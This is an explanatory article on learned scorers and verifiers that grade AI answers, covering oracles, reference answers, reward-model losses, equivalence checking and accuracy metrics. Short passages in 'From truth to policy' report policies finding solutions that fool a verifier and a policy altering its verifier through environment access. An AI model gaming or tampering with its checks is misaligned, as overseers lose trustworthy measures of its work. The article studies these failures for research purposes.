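# Learned scorers of AI answers and the assumption that their human oracle is right

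## Oracles, references and learned scorers

A learned scorer is a model trained to rate another model's answers as a trusted source, called the oracle, would have rated them. The oracle is usually a human expert or a panel of experts, and the approach assumes that it is right. Developers use scorers because training a language model takes judgments on far more answers than any group of experts could read. They collect the oracle's verdicts on a sample of answers, or ask the oracle to write one correct answer per question, and have the scorer rate the rest.

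### Policies, rewards and scores

A language model answers a question by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), drawing one, and repeating this until the answer is complete, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs. Researchers in reinforcement learning call any rule for choosing actions a policy, and they treat a language model as a policy whose action is its answer. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The policy produces an answer, the answer receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded answers more probable. The word "reward" comes from the study of animal behavior, where it meant a scale of how good an action is, according to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023).

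A score is also useful when the policy isn't trained on it. In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n answers to one question, the scorer rates them, and the user gets only the top-rated one.

Two training methods recur throughout the field. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model on crowdworkers' choices between pairs of texts, then train the language model to produce text that the reward model scores highly. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a check. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes the usual loop. The language model writes a group of answers to one question, a verifier compares each with an answer key or runs it against a test suite and returns 1 or 0, and the algorithm favors the answers that beat the group's average. If the verifier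 accepts two answers out of eight, the average is 0.25, so the accepted answers are 0.75 above it and the others 0.25 below. If all eight get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group. The calculation is the same whether or not the accepted answers are right, so, as Gupta and Joshi note, the method amplifies false positives (wrong answers that the verifier accepts) along with the right answers it accepts.

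### Notation

Suppose the question is "What is two thirds of three quarters?" and the model answers "0.5".

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | the question | two thirds of three quarters |
| $y$ | the policy's answer | "0.5" |
| $r^*(x,y)$ | true correctness: 1 if the answer is in fact right, 0 if not | 1 |
| $O(x,y)$ | the oracle's verdict on the answer | 1, from a competent teacher |
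| $y^*$ | the reference answer stored with the question | "1/2" |
| $V$ | the scorer's rating | 0, from a program that compares strings |

A reference-based scorer, $V(x,y,y^*)$, takes the question, the answer and the stored answer as inputs, while a reference-free scorer, $V(x,y)$, takes only the question and the answer. Many scorers return a number between 0 and 1, which a threshold turns into a verdict. Reinforcement learning textbooks, including *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), normally use $V$ for a value function, an estimate of future reward, but here $V$ always means the scorer.

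Gupta and Joshi define $r^*$ slightly differently, as the reward the designer intends, and note that this involves a choice. For example, a designer who cares about valid reasoning would count a correct number reached by flawed steps as a false positive. Below, $r^*$ scores only the answer itself unless the text says otherwise.

The distinction between $r^*$ and $O$ matters because a scorer's agreement with the oracle doesn't determine its true error rate. Suppose an oracle is wrong on 5% of answers and a scorer disagrees with it on 3%. The scorer gets 97% when tested against the oracle, but its true error rate could be as low as 2%, if every disagreement falls on one of the oracle's mistakes, or as high as 8%, if none does.

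### From truth to policy

Information about which answers are right reaches the policy through a chain:

$$r^* \;\to\; O \;\to\; y^* \;\to\; V \;\to\; \text{policy}$$

A human oracle's answers can differ from the truth because people make mistakes. Some items are hard for anyone, and annotators become distracted or tired as they work (Settles, 2010, *Active Learning Literature Survey*).

An expert acting as the oracle can judge any answer, including ones she had not thought of, but a reference is a single piece of text that leaves out most of her knowledge. It may omit other correct answers or contain a typing error. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which experimenters collected a model's supposedly wrong answers to use as bad labels. They found that 16.4% of these answers were correct, because the answer key was incomplete or the comparison with it had failed.

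The method of comparing an answer with its reference can differ a good deal even within one project. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses exact string matching for some question sets, a symbolic checker that recognizes equivalent mathematical expressions for others, and test cases for programs. For the remaining sets, it prompts a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the question, the reference and the answer, and asks for YES or NO. A general model used this way is called a model judge. Exact matching would reject "0.5" where the key has "1/2". Symbolic checkers also miss some equivalent answers. Gupta and Joshi report an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference.

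Some chains have no $y^*$. A reward model, for example, learns directly from the oracle's verdicts on a sample of answers. The risk at that step is that it learns a pattern in the sample that does not hold for the answers it rates later.

The last link differs from the others because the policy's answers change in response to the scorer. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, saw this with best-of-n selection alone, before any training on the score. The solutions chosen by their 6-billion-parameter verifier improved as the number of candidates rose to 400, then got worse. They suggest that a longer search eventually turns up solutions that fool the verifier. Gupta and Joshi add a cruder failure, in which the policy has enough access to its environment to alter the verifier. Their diagram of where errors enter begins at the reference labels,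 one step later than the chain above, so an expert's mistake and a clerk's misprint both appear in it as a wrong label.

### Three meanings of "oracle"

The technical use of "oracle" goes back to Turing's *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1938). Turing imagined a machine with access to some means of solving number-theoretic problems, "a kind of oracle as it were", and said about its nature only that it "cannot be a machine". The machine follows its table of rules except when it enters one special state, in which the oracle decides whether a given formula has a certain property. The machine's next state depends on the answer. Complexity theorists still use oracles, as black boxes that answer any question of a given kind in a single step. The oracle's answers are correct by definition, so nothing in the theory could count as the oracle making a mistake.

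In active learning, a branch of machine learning in which the algorithm chooses the examples it wants labeled, the oracle is typically a human annotator. Labeling can be slow. Settles reports that marking the individual sounds in recorded speech can take 400 times as long as the recording. He also observes that research in the field often assumes a single oracle who is always correct, and that in many real situations neither assumption holds. One remedy is to collect several labels for the same item, but the analysis he describes assumes that the item has a true label, which is not always the case. Settles recounts a 1992 experiment in which a learning algorithm composed its own images of handwritten characters for people to classify, and many of the images contained no recognizable symbol. A person can still pick a letter for such an image, in which case $O$ has a value but $r^*$ does not.

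Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, use the word "oracle" for the human judgment against which they measure a model. The mathematics comes from complexity theory. In *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), Chen, Kalai and Xi treat the oracle as a black-box function that might represent human judgment or a database such as the web. Their example is a long legal contract drafted by a model, in which every passage must be correct and human judgment dictates what correct means. Nobody wants to pay a lawyer to read the entire contract for one training label, so they aim for a procedure that needs very few human answers. The example comes from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), where Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras have two AI models argue before a verifier. The verifier, which in this literature is the party the models must convince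 and need not be a learned scorer, may consult human judgment only a fixed number of times, however long the underlying computation is. The three model human judgments first as deterministic and then as random. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) spells out the random version, in which each query gets a 0 or 1 drawn independently of all earlier draws, even when the query is an exact repeat.

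When alignment researchers borrowed the mathematics of oracles, they also borrowed the assumption that the oracle is never wrong, which isn't true of people. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that earlier debate work treats human judgments as defining what is correct. It instead treats the human as the verifier, and its guarantees include a bound on how often that person carries out a check incorrectly. Chen and colleagues argue that, because human judgment is error-prone, it is natural to consider computations whose output stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. They suggest asking several people and taking the majority as one way to achieve this. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) still assumes that the human can be trusted, but lists this among its premises as "good human input".

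For learned scorers, it is useful to define the oracle as the source whose verdicts on answers the scorer's builders take as correct. A source is the oracle if the builders record an error by the scorer when the two disagree. Under this definition, the oracle need not be human or reliable.

### Four hard cases

A wrong reference answer can come from a slip or a mistaken belief, and the answer itself doesn't show which. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, found an error in ProverBench, a set of formal mathematics problems. It gives the integer solutions of $x^2+y^2-1=4xy$ as $x+u\sqrt3=(2+\sqrt3)^n$, where $u=y-2x$, but $x$ and $u$ are swapped, and the left side should read $u+x\sqrt3$. For $n=1$, the correct formula gives $u=2$ and $x=1$, hence $y=4$, and both sides of the equation equal 16. The printed formula gives $x=2$ and $u=1$, hence $y=5$,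 and the sides equal 28 and 40. If someone stored the printed formula as a reference answer, the oracle would be the mathematician who supplied it, and the formula would be $y^*$. If she had made a slip, she would accept the correct formula on sight and proofreading would fix the error, but if she believed the swapped version, her own proofreading would confirm it. Cobbe and colleagues estimated from the agreement between their workers' answers that fewer than 2% of their problems contained breaking errors. Comparing workers' answers is good at catching slips but much weaker at catching mistakes that most people would make.

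When two experts disagree, $O(x,y)$ is undefined until someone picks a rule, such as asking a third expert or throwing the question out. The oracle is then the panel together with its rule, so changing the rule changes the oracle. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that current schemes for supervising AI research assume one person can give a clear and correct judgment on each subtask, while on some subtasks experts are likely to go on disagreeing. Its example is how much weight a particular experiment should carry in deciding whether an AI agent is scheming, that is, secretly working against its overseers. A random oracle that answers yes half the time would suit a single expert who wavers, but it describes two firm experts badly, because each independent draw carries new information, whereas asking the same two people again returns the same split.

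A rubric is a list of criteria that a good answer should meet, and developers often have a model judge check an answer against them. The oracle is whoever wrote the rubric. The rubric serves as the reference and the judge is the scorer, so even a flawless judge reproduces the rubric's faults. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi cite one comparison on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, in which policies trained on rubrics written without reference answers scored 32.0, against 35.9 for rubrics written with them. If a model wrote the rubric and no expert reviewed it, the model is the oracle. Gupta and Joshi also give a weak judge's error rates on medical rubrics as 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives (right answers rejected), measured against a panel of leading AI models. The panel is the oracle here, so these figures measure how often one model disagreed with several others.

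The proof checker is the most instructive of the four, since it comes closest to Turing's idea. Lean is a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a small program, its kernel, can check each proof. The kernel is about as near to infallible as anything in computing at checking whether a proof establishes a given formal statement. But somebody had to translate the problem into that statement. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so that 2 − 3 = 0, and a careless translation can change the problem's meaning without any warning. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe an early version of a problem in another set, CombiBench, whose hypotheses contradicted each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a trivial proof was enough. Their audit of five benchmarks and their offshoots produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them with mechanical proof of the defect. Many of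 the files are copies of one another, so the total is not an error rate. Here the kernel is the verifier and the formal statement is the reference. The oracle is the mathematician who can judge whether the statement matches the problem's intended meaning, which a passing proof does not show.

### Early history

Reward models trained on human comparisons became practical for complex tasks with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which tested them on Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to pick the better one. A neural network fitted to those choices then supplied the reward. Each experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. For comparison, the team also used a "synthetic oracle", a program that always preferred the clip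 with the higher reward in the underlying task. Like Turing's oracle, this program was always right. The human judges could make mistakes, and the training procedure assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random.

Over the following years, according to Lambert and colleagues, researchers applied the method to language. They started in 2019 with general text, asking people to choose among four continuations, then moved on to summaries, and later to question answering and chat models such as ChatGPT.

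Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI introduced verifiers trained on mathematics answers. They commissioned 8,500 school problems with worked solutions, each taking two to eight steps, and trained a language model to solve them. They then sampled 100 solutions for every training problem, labeled each one by its final answer alone, and trained a second model to output the probability that a solution is correct. On new problems, they used this verifier to rank 100 attempts and returned the top one. With enough training data, this improved results about as much as making the model 30 times bigger. A known flaw in the labels was that solutions with bad reasoning counted as correct if they happened to reach the right final number.

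The two projects used their oracles differently. Christiano and colleagues used human feedback to define the task. They had no reward function for a robot's backflip, for example, so a good backflip was whatever people preferred. The other project used an answer key for school mathematics problems, which have correct answers whether or not the key contains them. RLVR later used the check against the answer key directly as the reward. Gupta and Joshi trace the term to a training recipe called Tülu 3 and the method's popularity to DeepSeek-R1, and report that the method now underlies most open reasoning models.

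## How a scorer is trained and how it uses a reference

Some scorers learn from the oracle's verdicts and then rate new answers without a reference. Others compare each new answer with a stored reference, which is easier in principle because the scorer only has to decide whether the two answers are equivalent, without having to solve the problem.

### Training on verdicts

Suppose an oracle has marked a few thousand answers right or wrong. The scorer is a neural network that reads a question and an answer and outputs a number $s$ of any size. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(s)=1/(1+e^{-s})$, converts $s$ into a probability $p$ between 0 and 1. The usual training loss, binary cross-entropy, compares $p$ with the oracle's verdict $O$, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong:

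$$L = -\left[\,O\ln p + (1-O)\ln(1-p)\,\right]$$

An answer rated 0.9 has a loss of 0.105 if the oracle accepted it and 2.303 if the oracle rejected it. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss, which confident disagreements with the oracle raise the most. If the oracle accepted 70 out of 100 answers that the network cannot tell apart, their average loss is lowest when the network rates each one $p=0.7$. The output therefore estimates how likely the oracle is to accept an answer, and the loss formula does not include whether the answer is actually correct.

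For some tasks, such as writing a summary, there is no right answer to mark, but people can still say which of two texts is better. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns such choices into scores. It sets the probability that a person prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$ at the sigmoid of the difference between their scores. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made:

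$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(s(x,y^+) - s(x,y^-)\big)$$

Suppose a scorer gives the chosen answer 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, the preference probability is $1/(1+e^{-1.5}) = 0.818$, and the loss is $-\ln 0.818 = 0.201$. If the person had chosen the other answer, the probability would be 0.182 and the loss 1.701. Widening the gap from 1.5 to 3.0 reduces the loss from 0.201 to 0.049, so training keeps pushing the scores apart even when their order is already correct.

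Adding 100 to both scores gives 102.0 and 100.5, which still differ by 1.5, so the probability and the loss stay the same. The constant can vary from question to question, because each comparison is between two answers to the same question. Training therefore gives a score of 2.0 no absolute meaning. An answer that scores 2.0 is probably better than one that scores 0.5 on the same question, but both could be wrong, and an answer that scores 0.5 on another question could be right. Turning Bradley-Terry scores into probabilities of being right requires additional data in which answers are labeled right or wrong.

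Some developers use the comparison loss even when they have right/wrong labels. In *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*, Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2026) trained a scorer for Python programs this way. They sampled 128 programs for each problem, ran them against the problem's tests, and formed up to six pairs per problem, each with one passing and one failing program. About 4,700 of the problems came from programming competitions and about 7,300 from school mathematics. The oracle here is a test suite, and the trained scorer ranks new programs without running them.

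Orlanski and colleagues define a scorer's output, which lies between 0 and 1, as the probability that a program passes all its tests. Their training loss doesn't enforce that meaning, since it is the same for a pair scored 0.9 and 0.6 as for a pair scored 0.4 and 0.1. Ranking programs by score was 8.6 times as fast as running every test, but much less accurate on hard problems. Choosing the best of 64 programs for a competition problem gave a correct program 6.3% of the time with the larger of two scorers, compared with 20.7% with the full test suite.

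Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, give a formal definition of a verifier that suits relative scores. A reward model $r$ is a verifier with margin $\delta > 0$ if, for every question $x$, every right answer $y^+$ and every wrong answer $y^-$,

$$r(x,y^+) \ge r(x,y^-) + \delta$$

This is a demanding condition because it covers every wrong answer that anyone could write, including kinds that never appeared in training. But it only compares answers to the same question. Suppose right answers to question A score 5 and wrong ones 4, while right answers to question B score 2 and wrong ones 1. The model is then a verifier with margin 1, and best-of-n selection with it would return a right answer whenever the policy had written one. But no single threshold works for both questions. A threshold of 3, for example, accepts every wrong answer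 to A and rejects every right answer to B.

### Where the score comes from

Most scorers are adapted from language models. A language model turns the text into a long list of numbers, its hidden representation, and then computes from it the probability of each possible next token. A scalar scorer replaces that last step with a weighted sum of the numbers, which is the score. A generative scorer can still generate text. The developer either asks it whether the answer is good and uses the probability of the token "Yes" as the score, or has it write out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

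Razin and colleagues compare scalar scorers with implicit reward models, which score an answer using the language model's own probabilities. An implicit reward is proportional to the logarithm of how many times more probable the answer has become since training began. Although the two types can share the same data, loss and starting model, the implicit models depended more on exact wording and usually did worse when the experimenters paraphrased or translated the answers.

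The same work tests whether a model has to learn to solve a problem before it can learn to check solutions. The task was to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Scorers built on a model with a billion parameters told real cycles from false ones in at least 98% of test pairs. The implicit reward model, which can also generate answers, produced no valid cycles.

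Reinforcement learning can also train a generative scorer. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model answer mathematics questions. A rule-based program labeled each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the reference. They then showed the model its own answers without the references and rewarded it when its judgment matched the label. Half the answers in every batch were right, so the model could not do well by always giving the same verdict.

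To test the result, the researchers had the models judge solutions written by a different model. Practicing judgment raised the accuracy of the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, from 45.6% to 62.3%, while ordinary training on solving the problems left it at 46.0%. This advantage shrank with size, from 16 points to 10 for the 3-billion-parameter model and less than one for the 7-billion-parameter model. All three models were small, so these results are weak evidence of how much large ones would gain.

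Step-by-step scorers (process reward models) rate each step of a solution, so they can mark down one that reaches the right number through bad reasoning. However, they need a label for every step. Orlanski and colleagues chose not to use them because collecting those labels took extensive human work in earlier projects, and because scoring each step separately is slower.

### Comparing an answer with its reference

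A reference-based scorer has to find the final answer in the policy's response, put it in a standard form, and test whether it is equivalent to the reference. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, write this as

$$V(x,y,y^*) = \psi\big(\varepsilon(x,y),\,y^*\big)$$

where $\varepsilon$ extracts the final answer and $\psi$ returns 1 if it is equivalent to the reference and 0 if not.

A response to the earlier question, two thirds of three quarters, might mention 3/4, 2/3 and 6/12 before ending with "so the answer is 0.5". The extraction step has to pick out the 0.5. Rule-based verifiers usually search for a fixed phrase such as "The answer is" or for a box around the result, and they can pick the wrong number when a long response changes course halfway.

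Normalization then puts the answer and the reference in a standard form, for example by turning 0.5 into 1/2. It can also include repairing small syntax errors, simplifying algebra, making units agree and treating "alpha" and "α" as the same symbol. The equivalence test may then be a simple comparison. Answers in ordinary language are harder to standardize, so in the formal description in *xVerify*, the test measures how similar the two texts are in meaning and accepts the answer if the similarity reaches a chosen threshold.

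Rule-based normalization often fails to match answers that a student would recognize as equal. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists re-mark answers to six physics benchmarks. In one problem, three identical balls are tied together with a rope, a fourth is placed on top, and the task is to find the tension in the rope when each ball weighs $P$. The model GPT-5.6-Sol answered $P/(3\sqrt6)$, and the reference was $(\sqrt6/18)P$. Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by $\sqrt6$ gives $\sqrt6P/18$, so the two are equal. The benchmark's rule-based grader, which measures the edit distance between expressions, gave the model's answer a score of zero.

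In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) found similar failures in math-verify, a widely used open-source checker. It rejected $-4in$ when the reference was $-4n\mathrm{i}$, which differs only in the order of the factors and the typeface of the imaginary unit. It also rejected a correct generating function because the policy's answer used $m$ for the index of a product where the reference used $n$, and because the reference began with a few words of text.

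Better algebra would fix only some of these cases. If the task is to simplify 6/8, then "6/8" is equal to the reference "3/4" but still wrong. Models and tools wrongly accept equivalent formulas in simplification problems, an error that *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists among more than 30 recurring patterns of verifier error. Whether an approximation is acceptable also depends on the question. According to *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026), $1+3.14$ is not an acceptable substitute for $1+\pi$ in an exact calculation but can be in an applied problem that expects a rounded value. The equivalence test therefore needs the question as well as the two answers, but the $\psi$ in the formula above takes only the answers.

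### Prompted judges and fine-tuned verifiers

A prompted model judge can do all three steps at once, but the wording of the prompt matters. Liu and colleagues had trouble finding one prompt that worked for every dataset and had to write prompts in Chinese for a set of Chinese questions.

Cost is another obstacle. Chen, Yu and colleagues paid $13.09 to have GPT-4o judge a test set of about 6,100 answers. Having it reason in writing first raised the cost to $20.15 but raised accuracy only from 96.4% to 97.0%. Reinforcement learning needs far more verdicts. Training runs by Aggarwal and colleagues used up to 1,000 steps of 256 questions with 32 answers each, or about 8.2 million answers. Judging a run of that length with GPT-4o would have cost about $17,500 at the cheaper rate.

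A fine-tuned verifier is a smaller model that developers train on examples of equivalent and non-equivalent answers. For xVerify, Chen, Yu and colleagues collected responses from 19 language models to 24 question sets and trained verifiers on 43,204 examples. GPT-4o labeled every example twice, with different prompts. People checked the whole test set, but in the training set they checked only the harder mathematics problems and the cases where the two labels disagreed. The smallest xVerify model, with half a billion parameters, reached 96.9% accuracy on the test set, slightly higher than GPT-4o when it judged answers without written reasoning. The best rule-based framework reached 79.6%, but only on multiple-choice and mathematics questions, because it cannot handle the other two question types in the set.

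Liu and colleagues kept the hard cases for CompassVerifier. They began with more than 1.3 million responses and threw out those on which three smaller models agreed. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3, then judged the rest under several prompts. The cases where its verdicts agreed became training data, and human annotators labeled the remainder, most of which went into a test set called VerifierBench. Liu and colleagues also added rewritten formulas and examples built around common errors.

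The largest CompassVerifier, with 32 billion parameters, averaged 90.8% accuracy on VerifierBench, while GPT-4.1 averaged 81.1%. The half-billion-parameter xVerify model scored 96.9% on its own test set but 79.8% on VerifierBench. These figures depend heavily on how the developers chose the test cases. VerifierBench consists mostly of answers that models disagreed about, so a verifier's accuracy on ordinary answers should be higher.

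The rules that a fine-tuned verifier learns are hard to inspect, but AutoVerifier keeps its rules in readable form. Zhao and colleagues run a verifier on 5,000 labeled examples, group its recurring errors, and have a language model propose a rule for each group. One rule accepts "6.79" for a reference of "6.79Nm" if the question asks for the torque in newton meters. Rules that don't need judgment become code that can accept, reject or abstain, and this code enters the library only if it adds no new errors on the 5,000 examples. Rules that need judgment go into the prompt of a general model, GPT-5.4-Mini, which decides whenever all the code abstains.

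This system averaged 93.1% accuracy over four benchmarks, compared with 91.3% for its prompt without the code, 89.4% for the largest CompassVerifier and 65.8% for math-verify. The code settled 32% of cases without calling the model. Zhao and colleagues examined 80 of the remaining disagreements with the benchmark labels and attributed 53 to labeling problems or ambiguity. At this level of accuracy, a good part of the measured error may come from the labels.

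### Consulting a model only when the rule rejects

Rule-based checkers are fast, and their usual mistake is to reject right answers. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, therefore ask a model for a second opinion only on the rejections. They first measured the problem on a set of more than 250,000 mathematics questions. A rule-based verifier rejected 226,000 of the responses they sampled, and two language models agreed that 87,000 of these, or 38.5%, were right. They checked 200 of the 87,000 by hand and found one mistake. The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers. The share of right answers that the verifier rejected would also depend on how many right ones it accepted.

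TinyV is a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 159,000 examples that language models had labeled. An answer passes if either the rule or TinyV accepts it. Adding TinyV therefore lets through correct answers that the rule rejected, but wrong answers that the rule accepted still pass, as do any that TinyV accepts by mistake.

Xu and colleagues trained two policies with the rule alone and with TinyV added, which increased training costs by 6%. On 250 questions chosen because their answers are hard to verify, adding TinyV raised one policy's score from 58.6% to 68.7% and the other's from 62.7% to 69.1%. On three standard mathematics tests, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 4.8. The training questions also came from those where the rule had rejected right answers, so the experiment shows what TinyV can do under favorable conditions. The team also built a version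 that reasons before giving its verdict, but found it too slow for reinforcement learning.

### Using the policy's probability of the reference

It is also possible to skip the equivalence test. After the policy has written its reasoning $z$, the training program puts the reference in place of the policy's final answer and computes how probable the policy finds it:

$$R = \pi(y^* \mid x, z)$$

This method gives a higher reward to reasoning that makes the oracle's reference answer more probable. An implicit reward model instead uses the probability of the answer under evaluation.

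The method is closely related to exact string matching. If the policy sampled its final answer after $z$ and received a reward of 1 for reproducing the reference and 0 otherwise, its average reward would be exactly $\pi(y^* \mid x,z)$. Using this probability directly as the reward removes the sampling noise, so even a reference the policy would rarely produce gives some signal.

It also keeps the weakness of exact matching. Suppose that after reasoning correctly, the policy gives "0.5" a probability of 0.6 and "1/2" a probability of 0.3. If the reference is "1/2", the reward is 0.3, although the policy would answer correctly at least 90% of the time. Long references also lower the reward because it is the product of their token probabilities. Twenty tokens at 0.9 each give 0.12. Averaging the token probabilities instead avoids this, but then the reward is no longer the chance of an exact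 match.

### What each design needs from the oracle

| Scorer | What the oracle supplies | When | For which questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference-free, trained on labels | Verdicts on several answers per question, or choices between them | Before scorer training | A sample; the scorer then rates answers to other questions |
| Rule or prompted judge with a reference | One reference answer per question | Before anyone can score answers to that question | Every question |
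| Fine-tuned verifier with a reference | One reference answer per question, plus labels for equivalence | Equivalence labels before verifier training, references before scoring | References for every question, equivalence labels for a sample |
| Policy's probability of the reference | One reference answer per question | Before training on that question | Every question |

A reference-free scorer needs many expert verdicts for training and none afterwards. It can then rate answers to questions that no expert has seen, provided that what it learned from the sample also applies to them. A reference-based scorer needs less expert input per question, but it needs some for every question because it cannot score an answer without a reference.

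The two designs are often used in sequence. Cobbe and colleagues used an answer key to label school mathematics answers, then trained a verifier on those labels that worked without the key. Chen, Wang and colleagues did the same with their self-judging models. An expert who writes one reference can therefore label any number of sampled answers, though any errors in comparing them with the reference end up in the labels.

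The equivalence labels described above came mainly from GPT-4o for xVerify, from DeepSeek-V3 for CompassVerifier and from two other language models for TinyV. Human experts supplied few of them. A fine-tuned verifier therefore has two oracles, the person who wrote the reference and the model whose labels trained it to recognize a match.

For some tasks, nobody can write a single reference. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) studies instructions with several requirements, such as a request for exactly three bullet points that mention Paris and avoid the word "travel". A language model turns each instruction into a checklist, and a model judge checks the items one at a time. The reward is the fraction that pass, so a response that meets two of the three requirements gets 2/3. Averaging the judgments reduces the effect of the judge's random errors, but it also rewards the policy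 for incomplete work. Training on these rewards raised scores by up to 11.1 points on an instruction-following test that a program marks by rule.

### Verifiers compared as training rewards

Aggarwal and colleagues tested how much the choice of verifier matters when a policy trains on its verdicts. They used the Principia Collection, a set of 248,748 graduate-level problems whose answers are equations, sets, matrices and other objects with many equivalent forms. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, generated the problems and answered each one eight times. An answer became the reference if at least five of the eight attempts agreed on it. The oracle is therefore the model's majority vote, and no human expert wrote any of the references.

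To compare verifiers, they first collected 200 cases where math-verify and OpenAI's o3 model disagreed about equivalence, and had two people label each one. The two labels matched in 168 cases. Of these, o3 was right in 94.05% and math-verify in the other 5.95%. Because the sample contained only disagreements, these figures show which verdict to trust when the two conflict, but they don't measure how often math-verify is wrong in general.

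On the same cases, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human labels 95.2% of the time and the largest CompassVerifier 91.7%. Qwen3-4B, a general model with only 4 billion parameters, reached 92.3%. This is hard to reconcile with the results on VerifierBench, where the larger Qwen3-8B averaged 59.1%. Two features of VerifierBench may partly explain the difference: it excludes cases on which the smaller models agreed, and its developers asked for a verdict without written reasoning. Neither benchmark establishes whether a fine-tuned verifier or a general model is the better choice.

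Aggarwal and colleagues then trained the same small policy with three different verifiers on two datasets. One of them, DeepScaleR, consists of competition problems, mostly with short numerical answers. The table gives the policy's average score across several mathematics and science benchmarks.

| Verifier used as the reward | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on the Principia Collection |
|---|---|---|
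| None (before training) | 13.31 | 13.31 |
| math-verify, a rule-based checker | 28.67 | 16.30 |
| general-verifier, a fine-tuned model | 29.93 | 9.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a prompted model | 30.45 | 31.80 |

The choice of verifier made a difference of less than two points when answers were numerical, but it determined whether training worked when answers were complex. GPT-OSS-120B had also produced the references for these complex problems, which could have favored it as a verifier. However, most of the benchmarks in the average use references from other sources, so the gain can't come only from the policy learning to agree with that model.

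General-verifier agreed with the human labels on 82.7% of the disputed cases, yet the policy trained on its verdicts ended up worse than before training. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that even a slightly imperfect verifier can do serious damage. General-verifier recognized 93% of the equivalent answers, about as many as GPT-OSS-120B, but 17% of the answers it accepted were wrong, compared with 3% for GPT-OSS-120B. These figures suggest that false positives caused the decline, though one failed training setup can't establish this. A single agreement rate doesn't separate false positives from false negatives.

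## Measuring how often a scorer is right

To measure a scorer's errors, researchers run it on answers that the oracle has labeled and count the answers on which the two differ. Real oracle labels contain mistakes, but every measure below treats the labels as correct, so $O$ and $r^*$ are the same.

### The confusion table

Each answer is right or wrong, and the scorer accepts or rejects it, which gives four possible outcomes. The table shows the number of each for a scorer that rated 1,000 answers, half of which are right.

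| | Scorer accepts | Scorer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 475 true positives | 25 false negatives | 500 |
| Wrong answers | 50 false positives | 450 true negatives | 500 |

Sensitivity, which machine learning papers usually call recall, is the share of right answers that the scorer accepts, here 475/500 = 0.95. Specificity is the share of wrong answers that the scorer rejects, 450/500 = 0.90. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, 475/525 = 0.905. A developer who rewards accepted answers needs to know the precision, because it is the share of rewards that go to right answers.

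Youden's J combines the two error rates:

$$J = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

In the example, J is 0.85, which is also the difference between the scorer's acceptance rates for right answers (95%) and wrong ones (10%). A scorer that accepts everything has a J of 0, because its sensitivity is 1 and its specificity is 0. A scorer that tosses a coin also has a J of 0. A negative J means that the scorer accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. The index comes from the study of forecasts and medical tests, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites versions of it from 1884 and 1950.

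J gives both kinds of error equal weight. A scorer that accepts every right answer and half the wrong ones has a J of 0.5, and so does one that accepts half the right answers and no wrong ones. An answer accepted by the second scorer is always right, but one accepted by the first may be wrong, so J is most informative when reported with the two rates used to calculate it.

### The effect of the base rate

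The base rate, $b$, is the share of answers that are right. Suppose the same scorer now rates 1,000 answers of which only 100 are right. It accepts 95 of the right answers and 90 of the 900 wrong ones. Precision is 95/185 = 0.514, so almost half of the accepted answers are wrong, although the scorer's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. Writing Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity, the general formula is

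$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{Se}\cdot b}{\text{Se}\cdot b + (1-\text{Sp})(1-b)}$$

A policy starting to train on hard questions has a low base rate of correct answers, so even a small false positive rate produces many false positives relative to true positives. To bring precision back to 0.905 in the example, the scorer would have to cut its false positive rate from 10% to 1.1%.

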